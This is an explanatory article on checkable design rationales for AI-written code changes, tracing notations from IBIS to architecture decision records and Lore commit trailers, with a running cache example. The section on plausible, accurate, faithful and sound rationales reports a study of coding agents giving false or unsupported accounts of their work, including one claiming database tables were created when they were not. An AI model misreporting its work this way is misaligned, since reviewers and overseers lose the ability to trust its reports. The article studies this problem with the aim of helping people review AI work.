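# Requiring checkable design rationales for AI-made changes

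## What a design rationale is and why one is asked of an AI

A design rationale is a record of why a designer made a particular choice, including the need behind it, the goals, the options rejected and the evidence for the option chosen. The idea is older than AI programming tools. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which proposes a way of working with AI programmers built around explicit decisions, draws on a tradition that treats written reasoning as a "coproduct of design". In software, a design is usually a change to existing code. AI systems now often write these changes, which has led to the proposal that they attach their reasons to each one in a form that people can check.

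### A cache that lasts 60 seconds

Suppose an online shop has a page of products with prices, and its web service sends the same slow query to a database every time somebody opens the page. The shop's developers ask a coding agent to make the page faster. (A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes over many steps with little supervision.) The agent adds a cache, so the service keeps the query's result in memory and reuses it for 60 seconds before querying the database again. At 50 visits a second, this cuts the number of queries from 3,000 a minute to one. However, customers may see prices that are up to a minute out of date.

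The agent saves its work as a commit, an entry in the project's history that holds the changed lines and a short message. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code, with a description. Next, small programs called automated tests run the code and check whether it behaves as the developers expect. Finally, in code review, another developer reads the change and approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions.

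The reviewer reads the diff, the perhaps a dozen lines that the change adds and removes. The new code checks the cache before it queries the database, and a constant sets the cache lifetime to 60 seconds. A competent reader can tell from those lines what the service will now do, but not why the agent chose a cache instead of an index (a lookup structure that spares the database from scanning a whole table), why the lifetime is 60 seconds and not 5 or 600, or whether the agent tried something else first and gave up. The tests are little help because they would also pass at 600, unless somebody has written one about stale prices.

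Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, gives a similar list: why retries stop where they do, which team owns a field, and which approach somebody tried and rejected. Gholinejad grants that a more capable agent will infer more from code, but it cannot infer a decision that left no trace. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, calls this missing part of a commit its "Decision Shadow".

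Now suppose the agent does write a description: "The product query took up most of the page's loading time. An index made little difference. The shop changes its prices about once an hour, so a minute's delay does no harm. The typical loading time fell from 800 to 120 milliseconds, and all tests pass." This is a short design rationale, and a sceptical reviewer could check its claims one by one against logs, the price history and a fresh measurement.

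### The parts of a rationale

"Why is the code this way?" is several questions in one. Al Safwan and Servant (2019), in *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, interviewed 20 developers and asked each to break the rationale of a commit into parts. They then showed each developer a nine-part model drawn from earlier research and let them add or remove parts. They merged the answers into 15 components and surveyed 24 more developers about how often people need, find and record each one. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, build on the same taxonomy, which sorts the components into four themes: the change's objective, design, execution and evaluation. The answers below are for the invented cache.

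| Theme | Component | Question | The cache change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Goal | What should the change achieve? | A faster product page |
| | Need | Why does anybody want that? | Customers leave while the page loads |
| | Benefits | What good comes of it? | Shorter waits and a less busy database |
| Design | Constraints | What limited the choice? | No price may be more than five minutes old |
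| | Alternatives | What else could the author have done? | Add an index |
| | Selected alternative | Why this option? | The index made little difference |
| | Dependency | Which other changes does it rely on? | None |
| Execution | Committer | Who made the change? | The agent, at a developer's request |
| | Time | Why at that moment? | A sale starts next week |
| | Location | Which files changed? | The product page's module |
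| | Modifications | What exactly changed? | A cache lookup and a 60-second limit |
| | Explanation of modifications | How does the new code work? | It queries again once the stored result is 60 seconds old |
| Evaluation | Validation | How does the change achieve the goal? | Loading time fell from 800 to 120 milliseconds |
| | Maturity stage | How finished is it? | Ready for one server, untried on several |
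| | Side effects | What else will happen? | Some customers see a price up to a minute old |

Version control, the software that keeps a project's history, automatically records some of the components in this table. Sun and colleagues count all five execution components as available from its records, so they left them out of their analysis. This seems only partly true of time, because the question is why the author made the change at that moment, and a timestamp shows only when it was made. The other ten components are available only if somebody writes them down.

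Often nobody records the rationale. The developers whom Al Safwan and Servant questioned recorded four components least: the alternatives, the reason for the selected one, the constraints and the maturity stage. They had the most trouble finding side effects and alternatives. In the shop's case, a record with these gaps would omit the failed index and the five-minute limit on old prices, which a later developer needs to know about before raising 60 to 600.

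Developers disagreed about what a rationale should include. Three of the 20 interviewees struck out alternatives, one of them because nobody implements an alternative. Another struck out validation, saying it "answers why the code is correct, not the rationale". Most of the others kept both, and a record without evidence would be hard to check. But the objection to validation draws a distinction that matters a good deal when the author is a machine, between evidence that a change works and the reason it was chosen.

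### Plausible, accurate, faithful, sound

People who call a rationale "good" may mean any of four things. A rationale is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. It is accurate if its statements about actions and results agree with the records, such as the log of a test run. It is faithful if the reasons it gives influenced the choice, so that without them the agent would have been less likely to choose as it did. It is sound if its reasons and evidence support the change, whatever led the agent to make it.

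Each of these can hold while the other three fail. For example, the agent in the earlier description might never have tried an index or timed the page. It might have written a 60-second cache because a neighbouring file has one, even though the shop reprices hundreds of items every few seconds during flash sales. The description would then read just as well but be inaccurate, unfaithful and unsound.

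In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of a convincing but false account. A user's database lacked some tables. The agent added calls to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment, so the tables had never been created. Yang and colleagues call this unfaithful reporting, and they found at least one such false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports. "Inaccurate" is a more useful word here because the fault lies in the account of what happened, and "faithful" can then keep its narrower sense for reasons. They also note that an agent can report unfinished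 work accurately and can misdescribe work that succeeded.

A rationale can be factually accurate and still fail the other requirements. Suppose the agent reports that it added a cache and that all the tests passed, then says the cache is the right choice because they passed. The logs confirm both facts, but no competent reviewer would accept passing tests as a reason to prefer a cache to an index. The test results came after the choice, so they cannot have influenced it. And none of the tests covers stale prices, so passing them doesn't show that a minute's delay is harmless.

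A reason can be faithful but have no other merit. For example, an agent might write that it chose 60 seconds because the neighbouring file uses 60 seconds. This reason is faithful because the agent would have written 30 if the file had contained 30. But the reviewer is rightly unconvinced, because that file stores delivery areas, which change twice a year. If the same description says that the whole test suite ran, when the agent ran only a single test, the description is also inaccurate.

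Soundness alone is the hardest case to picture. Suppose the agent copies the 60 as before and only later finds the shop's import schedule, which shows that new prices arrive once a night. It cites the schedule as its reason. The schedule is real and supports the change, but it played no part in the choice. It is therefore a post hoc reason, one first produced after the decision it is meant to justify. The agent also claims to have confirmed the timing in server logs that it never opened. The reviewer, who remembers when staff changed prices by hand all day, does not believe any of the rationale.

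A reader can judge only plausibility from the text alone. Checking accuracy requires the logs, and checking soundness requires facts about the shop. To check faithfulness, someone would have to rerun the agent with the neighbouring file altered and see whether the 60 changes too. Which property matters most depends on the decision. A reviewer deciding whether to merge the cache needs the justification to be sound, but not necessarily faithful. A manager deciding whether to let the agent merge its own changes next month has more use for accuracy and faithfulness, because these bear on how the agent will behave when nobody reviews its work.

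### Why the demand has grown

The most obvious reason to ask an AI for design rationales is the volume of its work. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). AI is also taking on more research. In one Anthropic project, people chose an AI safety problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents designed every experiment over 800 cumulative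 hours. Asking later why the agents dropped a line of inquiry is much like asking about the 60 seconds.

When a person changes code without recording why, other developers have traditionally had to ask them. This has never been reliable: one developer told Al Safwan and Servant of giving up the search when there was no record and the author had left the company. With an AI agent, the reasons can be lost as soon as the session ends. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context window (the text the model has to work from), and according to Anthropic's documentation, only written instructions and saved notes carry knowledge across sessions. If a developer opens a new session and asks why the cache lasts 60 seconds, the agent will answer, but unless someone saved the reason, it can only reconstruct one from the code and whatever records remain.

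The same gap exists for agents. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers, some of whom had begun to use written decision records as a memory for their agents. "They have a memory of a one-day fly," one participant said. Agents do leave a fuller record than people in one respect, because software can log an agent's whole trajectory, meaning its messages, commands and tool outputs. But Stetsenko notes that the transcript for a single feature may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a reviewer with twenty pull requests waiting will not read it.

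Reviewers' time is already short. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different dates. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic also calls human review a new bottleneck. Gholinejad points out that if people can review *c* changes a day and agents submit *r*, then once *r* exceeds *c* the share that anyone reads is *c*/*r*. A team that can read 40 changes a day and receives 320 reads one in eight. Reviewers may also understand AI-generated changes less well. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, although the survey's sponsor sells AI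 code review and has an interest in the answer.

Of those respondents, 47% said that their organisations also rely on agents to review code the agents wrote. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But an AI reviewer still needs the reasons behind a design. If nobody has written down that the shop's prices may be at most five minutes old, an AI reviewer is no better able than a human to object to a cache that lasts ten.

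Responsibility has stayed with people. "It should never be 'the AI did it'," said a participant in a discussion reported by van Heesch and colleagues, and the group agreed that a human must always be accountable. The group also worried about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding when people approve AI decisions without thinking them through. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, has a policy based on a similar view. Its contributors may use AI tools, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The policy strongly recommends that they write the pull request description themselves, covering the motivation, the approach, the expected impact and any open questions. An agent could write all of this, but the maintainers want a person to do it because they treat the writing as a way to ensure that somebody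 has understood the change.

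## Why earlier systems for recording design reasons went unused

Researchers have been developing ways to record the reasons for a design since at least 1970. They produced several careful notations and a good deal of software, but working designers adopted very little of this work. Any rule that AI systems must explain their changes requires the same kind of record, so the causes of that failure matter here.

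### Issues, options and claims

The design theorist Horst Rittel and his collaborator Werner Kunz published the first of these notations, the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), in 1970. According to *Making Design Rationale Matter*, by Branham, Harrison and McCrickard, Rittel thought that real design problems have no right answers, only better and worse ones, and that the people affected will disagree even about what the problem is. He called such problems "wicked". IBIS was therefore a way to organise an argument. Rittel and Kunz tried it in three pilot studies in the field before they wrote about it.

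An IBIS record begins with an issue, which is a question the group has to settle. People then propose positions, which are possible answers, and attach arguments for or against each. An argument may raise a further issue with positions of its own, so the record grows into a tree. For the online shop's slow product page, the first issue is how to make the page faster. "Add a cache" and "add an index" are two positions. "Customers may see old prices" is an argument against the cache, and it raises a second issue, which is how long the cache should keep a result.

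A graphical version, gIBIS, followed in the late 1980s. It showed the record as a map of issues, positions and arguments, and labeled each link to show, for example, whether an argument supported a position or objected to it. According to the textbook chapter *HCI in the software process*, IBIS and its descendants are for use during design meetings and preserve the order of a team's discussion.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, presents a notation called QOC that describes the choices open to the designers rather than the history of their discussions. The questions need not be ones anybody asked in a meeting. The analyst writes down a question, the options that would answer it, and the criteria for a good answer. The analyst then marks each option as doing well or badly on each criterion and draws a box around the chosen option.

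Take the question of how long the shop's cache should keep a result.

| Criterion | 5 seconds | 60 seconds (chosen) | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few database queries | − (12 a minute) | + (1 a minute) | + (1 every ten minutes) |
| No price more than five minutes old | + | + | − |
| A corrected price appears within ten seconds | + | − | − |

The table rules out 600 seconds, which breaks the five-minute limit. But 5 and 60 seconds each have two plus signs, and the table doesn't show why the team preferred 60. As the textbook chapter points out, QOC has no way to record that one criterion matters more than another. The marks also don't show how well an option meets a criterion. Twelve queries a minute gets a minus even though it is 99.6% fewer than the 3,000 the page sent before. (The figures in brackets are an addition, since a plain QOC diagram has only the two kinds of link.) Even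 so, a later developer who wanted to raise the value to 600 seconds would find the objection in the second row.

In *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment*, Lee (1989) wanted a record that a computer could also work with. DRL has alternatives and goals, which correspond roughly to options and criteria, as well as claims. Every link between an alternative and a goal is itself a claim, so people can support, deny or qualify it. In Lee's example, a team is choosing a programming language. "Lisp provides high level features" supports the claim that using Lisp helps to minimise development time, and a colleague may dispute either statement. Lee did not distinguish facts from opinions, because supposed facts often turn out to be wrong. Instead, each claim has a measure of how far people accept it.

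For the cache, somebody might enter "the shop changes its prices about once an hour" to support the choice of 60 seconds. If a colleague later added that flash sales change prices every few seconds, the software could lower the degree of acceptance of the first claim and of any claims that depended on it. Lee also wanted the software to find past decisions with similar goals. But the method for combining degrees of acceptance was unfinished. Lee doubted that the assumptions behind the standard methods, including Bayesian ones, were realistic, and was willing to let people do the weighing instead.

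This power required a lot of bookkeeping. DRL has 18 kinds of relation, and the system links every new alternative to every goal. The table above would start out in DRL as nine unevaluated claims.

### What the tools promised and what evaluations found

The notations' supporters expected designers to think harder about options and arguments if they had to set them out. They also expected the record to show later maintainers which options the designer had rejected and why. MacLean and colleagues hoped for both benefits. Some researchers also expected designers to reuse the reasoning in new products. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recall assuming that design teams would enter their own issues and decisions during meetings once the software was easy enough. Conklin had helped to build gIBIS. There was still the "capture problem" of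 getting the reasons into the system at all.

Later tools were more closely tied to the code. The slide *Related Work* lists DRL as the basis for the representation in InfoRat, an early tool by Janet Burge. Burge and David Brown later built SEURAT, which used recorded rationale to support software maintenance. SEURAT is meant to make the reasons available when someone is about to change the code, which is close to what a reviewer of AI-made changes needs. It still depends on someone having recorded those reasons.

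Field results were sparse and mostly discouraging. Conklin and colleagues cite a 1994 survey that found rather weak evidence that the systems were usable or useful, given the effort that went into building them. gIBIS had some success in an industrial case study, which encouraged a commercial product, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. A few organisations used QuestMap for a long time, but it did not survive in the market.

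Burge's review, *Design rationale* (2008), found that many rationale projects, if not most, had received little or no empirical evaluation after more than 30 years of research. Few studies had examined what practitioners needed. Branham and colleagues add that most tests took place in laboratories. Nobody had shown whether a good record of reasons is generally worth keeping, because so few teams kept one for long enough to find out.

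There is better evidence that people want the reasons. Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, describe a study by Karsenty of the questions people asked in design evaluation meetings. Questions about rationale were by far the most frequent, but the rationale documents answered only 41% of them. Sometimes the analysts had not captured the relevant question, option or criterion, and sometimes readers did not understand what the analysts had written. Readers who find no answer to about three in five of their questions may well stop consulting the documents and ask a colleague instead.

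### Five barriers

**Writing interrupts design.** Horner and Atwood draw on the philosopher Donald Schön, who observed that designers reflect most when something breaks or surprises them. They then need their attention for the problem and have little left for filling in a form. During routine work they have attention to spare but see nothing worth recording. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1996) points out that designers also make some decisions implicitly, in the act of building, so part of the rationale has to be reconstructed afterwards. A developer who types 60 out of habit, for example, has no argument to write down. The paper adds that a full account would not be desirable, because many issues are trivial and the writing would take too much effort away from design. When time is short, teams cut this sort of overhead first.

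**The writer does the work and somebody else benefits.** Horner and Atwood take this point from Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups so often fails. Grudin advised that the people who do the extra work should also gain from it. Design rationale breaks this rule almost by definition. The designer already knows why the cache lasts 60 seconds, and the person who will need to know may not join the company for another three years. The Design Rationale Group (2010) at MIT wrote that, to designers, rationales seem "more trouble than they are worth".

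Moving the work from designers to readers does not help much. If designers may write whatever they like, later readers have to search through it, and they give up if the search takes too long. Designers then have even less reason to write. They also get no feedback on whether their notes help anyone, since the software can confirm only that it has stored them. An AI author would not resent the extra work, but that leaves open who would check what it writes.

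Conklin and colleagues tried to give teams an immediate benefit from recording their reasons with a system called Compendium. During a meeting, a trained facilitator builds a map of the issues on a projected screen while the others talk. This makes the discussion clearer, and the team hardly has to learn the notation. They report that this works well, but they are describing their own experience with a system they built. It also suits meetings better than everyday programming, because companies are unlikely to assign a facilitator to a developer making a small change, such as adding a cache.

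**Formal structure is hard to impose early.** Reports of "cognitive overhead" and "premature structuring" appeared soon after people began using gIBIS and similar systems. Users had to break their thoughts into separate items and give each a name and a type, which seemed to get in the way of thinking, and the resulting structures were hard to change. Suppose a developer thinks, "Maybe cache it, but what about the prices?" In gIBIS, the developer has to decide whether this is a position with an argument against it or a new issue about prices before knowing whether the idea is any good.

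One remedy is to take rough notes first and add structure later, which researchers call incremental formalisation. This makes it easier to start, but somebody still has to come back and add the structure. Horner and Atwood describe the underlying trade-off, which is that free text is easier to write but harder to index than structured entries. Many software teams now accept very little structure and keep short plain-text decision records beside their code.

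**Records are hard to find again and go stale.** A designer can't know which reasons a stranger will want in five years, and the stranger may not know what to search for. A developer who plans to raise the shop's cache lifetime to 600 seconds might search for "cache" and miss a note about the five-minute limit because somebody filed it under "pricing". Reasons also depend on circumstances, so an argument that was good when prices changed hourly is a bad one during flash sales, yet the old record will look just as convincing.

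Hooey and Foyle (2007), in *Requirements for a Design Rationale Capture Tool to Support NASA's Complex Systems*, write that ordinary document archives offer no easy way to carry a changed requirement through the rest of the design record. DRL could in principle do this by tracking dependencies, but only those that somebody had entered. Hooey and Foyle saw the practical effects of lost reasoning at NASA, which was then working on Constellation, its programme of new crewed spacecraft. NASA could not easily draw on the reasoning behind Apollo in the 1960s because nobody had captured it in a usable form. They also found that designers rarely documented the options they had rejected. Years later, Al Safwan and Servant found the same gap in the records of the developers they surveyed.

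**Candid reasons can be used against the writer.** An honest rationale for the cache might read: "Some customers will see a wrong price during flash sales, but we have to ship by Friday." That sentence would help a maintainer, but it would also help the lawyer of a customer who had paid too much. Horner and Atwood write that people leave such things out for several reasons. Rivals may learn from a record, politically awkward considerations may later harm the people who wrote them down, and staff who work around an official procedure do not want to document that they do so. Hooey and Foyle recommend private, password-protected areas where designers can develop ideas before sharing them, partly because designers want to keep ownership of ideas that a project does not use. Private notes may be franker, but they do not help a reviewer who cannot open them.

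The last barrier, fear of blame, seems to merit separate treatment because it can lead to a complete, tidy record that omits the real reason. Making records easier to write does not prevent this. The other four barriers mostly lead to missing or useless records, which a reader can often recognise as such.

It is hard to tell which barrier mattered most. Horner and Atwood reason mainly from theories of design and earlier reports, and nobody seems to have removed one barrier at a time to see whether designers start recording their reasons.

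### Faking a rational process

If designers can't record their reasoning as it happens, perhaps they should write a tidied account instead. Parnas and Clements made the best-known case for this in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). They begin by arguing that nobody designs software by deducing it from requirements. Clients do not know exactly what they want. Many facts emerge only during programming, and some force designers to backtrack. Requirements change for outside reasons. Designers also bring along favourite ideas, or reuse old software because it is cheaper. Even small textbook examples have been heavily revised, and show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

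Their advice is to work out what an ideal process would look like, follow it as closely as possible, and write the documents it would have produced. When a fact is missing, the designers note the gap and carry on. When they find an error, they correct it in that document and all later ones that depend on it. The same applies to maintenance, so if the shop cut its cache lifetime from 60 seconds to 10, the developers would rewrite the design documents as though 10 had been the plan from the start.

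Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics. Mathematicians often find a first proof through a tortuous search, and they polish it before publishing because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how somebody found it. Maintainers likewise want to understand the program without retracing its discovery.

They make one important exception to the tidying. The documents should include every alternative the designers rejected, with the reasons for considering it and for rejecting it. The shop's documents would therefore list 60 seconds as a rejected option. Without this rule, a later developer could easily try it again.

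In Parnas and Clements's proposal, designers work out the design in the documents, and no decision counts as made until it is written there. The documents are therefore less of an afterthought than the word "fake" suggests. This partly answers Grudin's objection, because the people who write the documents also use them every day. It also gives people a chance to catch errors while somebody still remembers the facts.

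Their evidence that the effort is worthwhile is a single case, the software requirements document for the A-7E military aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose tests, and developers used it to describe what a change could and could not touch. This supports careful documentation, but it is weaker support for recording rejected designs, because a requirements document of this kind is supposed to leave out design decisions. Parnas also co-wrote the document. Bharadwaj (2003), in *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method*, later took up the idea with formal documents that software tools can help assess for quality.

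Parnas and Clements accept a sound justification even if it isn't faithful. This is often the right choice for a maintainer, but it requires a good deal of trust in the writer. The comparison with proofs works because a mathematician can check a polished proof line by line without trusting the person who wrote it. A reader can't check "we tried an index and it made little difference" this way, because it reports something that happened, and it is useful only if it is accurate.

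So the writer has to know which alternatives the team really considered and report them honestly, even while tidying everything else. The writer must also understand the finished program well enough to notice when a neat reason does not fit it. Parnas and Clements could reasonably expect this of engineers who had built the system, would keep working from the documents, and had colleagues who reviewed each document for accuracy, but a coding agent may meet none of these conditions.

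## Architecture decision records and decision notes in commits

An architecture decision record (ADR) takes far less work than the documents Parnas and Clements had in mind. It is a one- or two-page text file about one important decision, which the team keeps in the same repository as the code. Michael Nygard introduced the format in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Nygard with the name but not with the idea of a decision log, which is older.

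### Nygard's five fields

Nygard had in mind a developer who joins a project and finds a puzzling decision. Without the reasons, the newcomer can accept it blindly, even if it no longer makes sense, or reverse it blindly and perhaps break something that no test covers. Anyone who finds the shop's 60-second cache is in this position. An ADR for the cache might look like this.

| Field | What goes in it | The cache |
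|---|---|---|
| Title | A number and a short noun phrase | ADR 12: 60-second cache for product prices |
| Status | Proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded | Accepted |
| Context | The facts and competing pressures, in neutral language | The product page is slow. No price may be more than five minutes old. |
| Decision | The response, in full sentences that begin "We will" | We will keep the result of the product query in memory for 60 seconds. |
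| Consequences | All the effects, good and bad | The page loads faster. Some customers see a price up to a minute old. |

Suppose flash sales later make 60 seconds too long. The developers write a new record, ADR 19, with a lifetime of 10 seconds, and change the status of ADR 12 to "superseded by ADR 19". They keep the text of ADR 12 and never reuse its number. Unlike the tidied documents that Parnas and Clements recommended, the two records show that the team once used 60 seconds and what changed.

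Nygard's post is laid out as an ADR, so it is also an example of one. In the context section, Nygard describes the newcomer's dilemma and complains that nobody reads or updates large documents. The decision section begins "We will keep a collection of records" and gives the rules for writing them. The status is "Accepted". Under consequences, Nygard expects that everyone will be able to see the motivation for earlier decisions, and that the consequences of one record will often become the context of the next. The record is clear and persuasive, but its consequences section mentions no drawbacks, even though Nygard wants writers to list every consequence, including the bad ones. An experience report at the end does mention one drawback, that managers and clients may not use version control.

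Many records are less detailed. RKE2 is a project that packages Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. Its first ADR, *Record architecture decisions* (2022), gives one sentence of context about needing to record decisions. The decision is to use ADRs as Nygard described them, and the consequences field refers the reader to Nygard's article. This record would pass a rule that only checked for filled fields, even though it gives no reason particular to RKE2.

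### Why the format spread

Storing records with the code removed some of the barriers that had made the older notations fail. A developer can write an ADR in an already open editor, without special software or a facilitator. One commit can contain both the code and the record, so a reviewer sees them together. Short files also have "at least a chance at being updated", as Nygard put it. Runde and Keeling describe a team at IBM that had no log of its decisions. Runde spent his first two months there chasing requirements through chat, email and phone calls, and the team then began to keep a log in its repository.

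Nygard's own evidence was limited. Six to ten developers had passed through projects with ADRs over about three months, and all of them said they appreciated the context. However, they were commenting as readers of the records, and the burden falls on the people who write them.

Nygard kept that burden low partly by omitting fields for rejected options and evidence, so the failed index would appear in the cache's record only if the writer thought to mention it under context. Jeff Tyree and Art Akerman had published a fuller template in 2005, with explicit rationale, assumptions and implications. MADR (Markdown Architectural Decision Records), from 2018, has a section for the options considered and the pros and cons of each.

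*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compared five templates for decision records. Two of the researchers first scored all five, and MADR (0.900 out of 1) and Nygard's format (0.868) scored highest. Tyree and Akerman's scored 0.761, mainly because it takes longer to fill in. Then 33 software engineering students wrote one record in each of the two leading formats, a week apart. Nygard's format did better, with a median of about 0.8 against 0.7. But the score gave the most weight to speed and ease of writing, and no student had to change a system using only someone else's record. Several students thought MADR explained the reasons better. For a reviewer checking an AI's choice, MADR's list of options is probably worth the extra writing time, especially if the AI does the writing.

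### How many projects keep them

In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (2023), Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues searched GitHub for text files whose names and folders suggested architecture decision records (ADRs), then checked the results by hand. This left 921 repositories with at least one ADR, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), which reuses the dataset. That is a tiny share of GitHub, although the number grows every year. Most of these projects use Nygard's template.

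About half of the repositories contain one to five records. *Context Matters* (2026) takes this as a sign that many teams give up after a trial. Buchgeher and colleagues say only that these projects have tried the idea without definitely adopting it. This seems fairer, because a small project may have made only three decisions worth recording. Where teams use ADRs more systematically, two or more people write them over a longer period.

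Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, counted 5,800 records in the same 921 repositories, or about six each. About 63% entered the repository with the status "accepted" or an equivalent, so they never went through a "proposed" stage. The team may have debated the decision elsewhere, or someone may have written the reasons after the code was finished, and the file looks the same in both cases. The study also found mostly small correlations between features of the records, such as length and frequency of updates, and measures of project quality, such as the time taken to resolve issues.

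Superseding one decision record can leave others out of date, because decisions depend on one another. In ADR 9 of Content Publisher, a program behind the British government's website GOV.UK, the team decided to save every edition of a document in the application's own database. That decision depends on the choice of a local data store in ADR 2, but ADR 9 doesn't mention ADR 2. If the team reversed ADR 2, nothing in ADR 9 would show readers that it was affected.

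The example comes from *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026), which collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 repositories. In a sample of 60 records, two AI annotators agreed on the type of 58 such dependencies, 16 of which were unwritten. An open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, found about 85% of the dependencies from the text, and about 68% of its suggestions were right. Teams had superseded only 66 of the 1,060 records. Sandulu and colleagues found two or three cases in which a reversal had left an outdated record standing, though they searched for unwritten links in only 30 of the 66. Stale ADRs may therefore be rarer than critics suppose, or teams may not bother to mark decisions as reversed.

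### Records as memory for agents

Coding agents' short memory gives teams a new reason to write decisions down. Agents also repeat known mistakes from one session to the next, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory. An ADR in the repository is available to every later session, but agents' own planning notes usually are not. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 saved plan files in only ten repositories.

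In July 2026, van Heesch and colleagues held a 90-minute focus group on AI in software architecture at EuroPLoP, a conference on software design patterns. Using ADRs as memory for agents was one of many topics. Several of the 22 participants already had AI write their records, and this was one of the least controversial uses discussed. The participants were much less willing to let AI make the decisions. They were open to AI generating options and comparing trade-offs, but they wanted a person to choose, partly because an AI does not know a team's skills or a company's plans. One participant's team had a document of binding rules that only people may edit.

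Drafting and deciding are hard to separate because a draft can contain reasons that nobody had. In a test, *GADR* (2026), a tool that writes ADRs from meeting transcripts, added a requirement for 500 simultaneous connections that was not in the transcript. A busy architect might well approve that line without checking it, a habit that Van Heesch and colleagues call "fly-by approval" and compare to dismissing cookie banners.

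The group's answer was to match scrutiny to "criticality", which one participant defined as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. A team can approve a choice with little review if it is well understood and easy to undo, and should examine one that is neither, such as moving the shop to a new database. This definition leaves out the harm a decision can do before it is reversed. The cache lifetime would get almost no scrutiny because anyone can change one number, but a lifetime of 600 seconds could overcharge thousands of customers before anybody changed it. Other participants seemed to recognise this when they spoke of the "blast radius" of a decision and of growing more careful near a live system with ten million users.

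These are opinions from one conference. Of the 18 participants who returned a questionnaire, 12 were academics and six worked in industry, and only five rated themselves proficient or expert in architecture. Nobody tested whether teams that follow the criticality rule make fewer mistakes.

### Lore: decisions in commit messages

ADRs are for large decisions, but most of an agent's choices are small, such as how often to retry a failed request. The natural place to record these is the commit message, which every change already has, but existing messages are often incomplete. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 44% of commit messages lack either what changed or why. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 commits that adapted instruction files for agents and found a stated goal in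 76.2% of the messages, but a stated need for the change in only 15.2%.

Lore, the proposal by Stetsenko, adds "trailers", which are labelled lines at the end of a message. Git, the most widely used version control software, can already search them. A Lore message for the cache might read:

```
Stop customers waiting for a slow product query

Constraint: No price may be more than five minutes old
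Rejected: Add an index | made little difference
Confidence: medium
Scope-risk: narrow
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Do not raise the lifetime above 300 seconds
Tested: Loading time on one server
Not-tested: Several servers, flash sales
```

A ninth label, "Related", points to other commits. All nine are optional. Before an agent edits a file, it runs a command that collects the constraints, rejected options and directives from that file's history. After the edit, it writes its own commit message in the same format for the next agent.

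Stetsenko measured none of Lore's benefits. Because of how Git works, a Lore message stays attached to its commit, travels with every copy of the repository and needs no extra software. The other claims are predictions, including that agents will stop retrying rejected approaches and that writing the trailers will take almost no effort. Stetsenko proposes a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one of them with Lore. It would compare how often the agents succeed, how long they take to reach a correct solution, how often they suggest a rejected approach again and how many rounds of review they need. With only two teams, though, it would be hard to tell Lore's effect from ordinary differences between the teams.

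Stetsenko also argues that a commit message, unlike an ADR, cannot become inconsistent with the code. The message does stay linked to its diff, but the constraints it records can become outdated. If the shop tightened its limit on old prices from five minutes to one, the old commit would still contain the instruction about 300 seconds. The proposal includes a command for finding constraints that may be out of date. "Confidence: medium" is only the commit author's own estimate, so a reviewer has nothing to check it against. Stetsenko concedes that the format makes trust auditable but doesn't solve the problem of trust.

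*PROJECTMEM* (Malo, 2026) describes a similar tool that keeps a log of decisions and failed attempts and can warn an agent about past failures before it edits a file. Malo used the tool for six months and showed that it is feasible, but whether it prevents repeated failures is still untested.

### Do records improve agents' later work?

Several experiments from 2026 are relevant, but none isolates the effect of recorded reasons. The closest, *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used 453 large changes in which an agent had broken something that used to work. Its system split each change into smaller commits with AI-written messages, then ran tests to find the commit that had probably caused the fault. Other agents tried to repair the code with or without this history. The history helped four of the six models, raising success from 26.9% to 31.3%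 for one and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. It made no difference to the fifth, and the sixth did slightly worse with it. The agents received the messages, the smaller diffs and the suspect commit together, so the messages may have contributed little to the gain.

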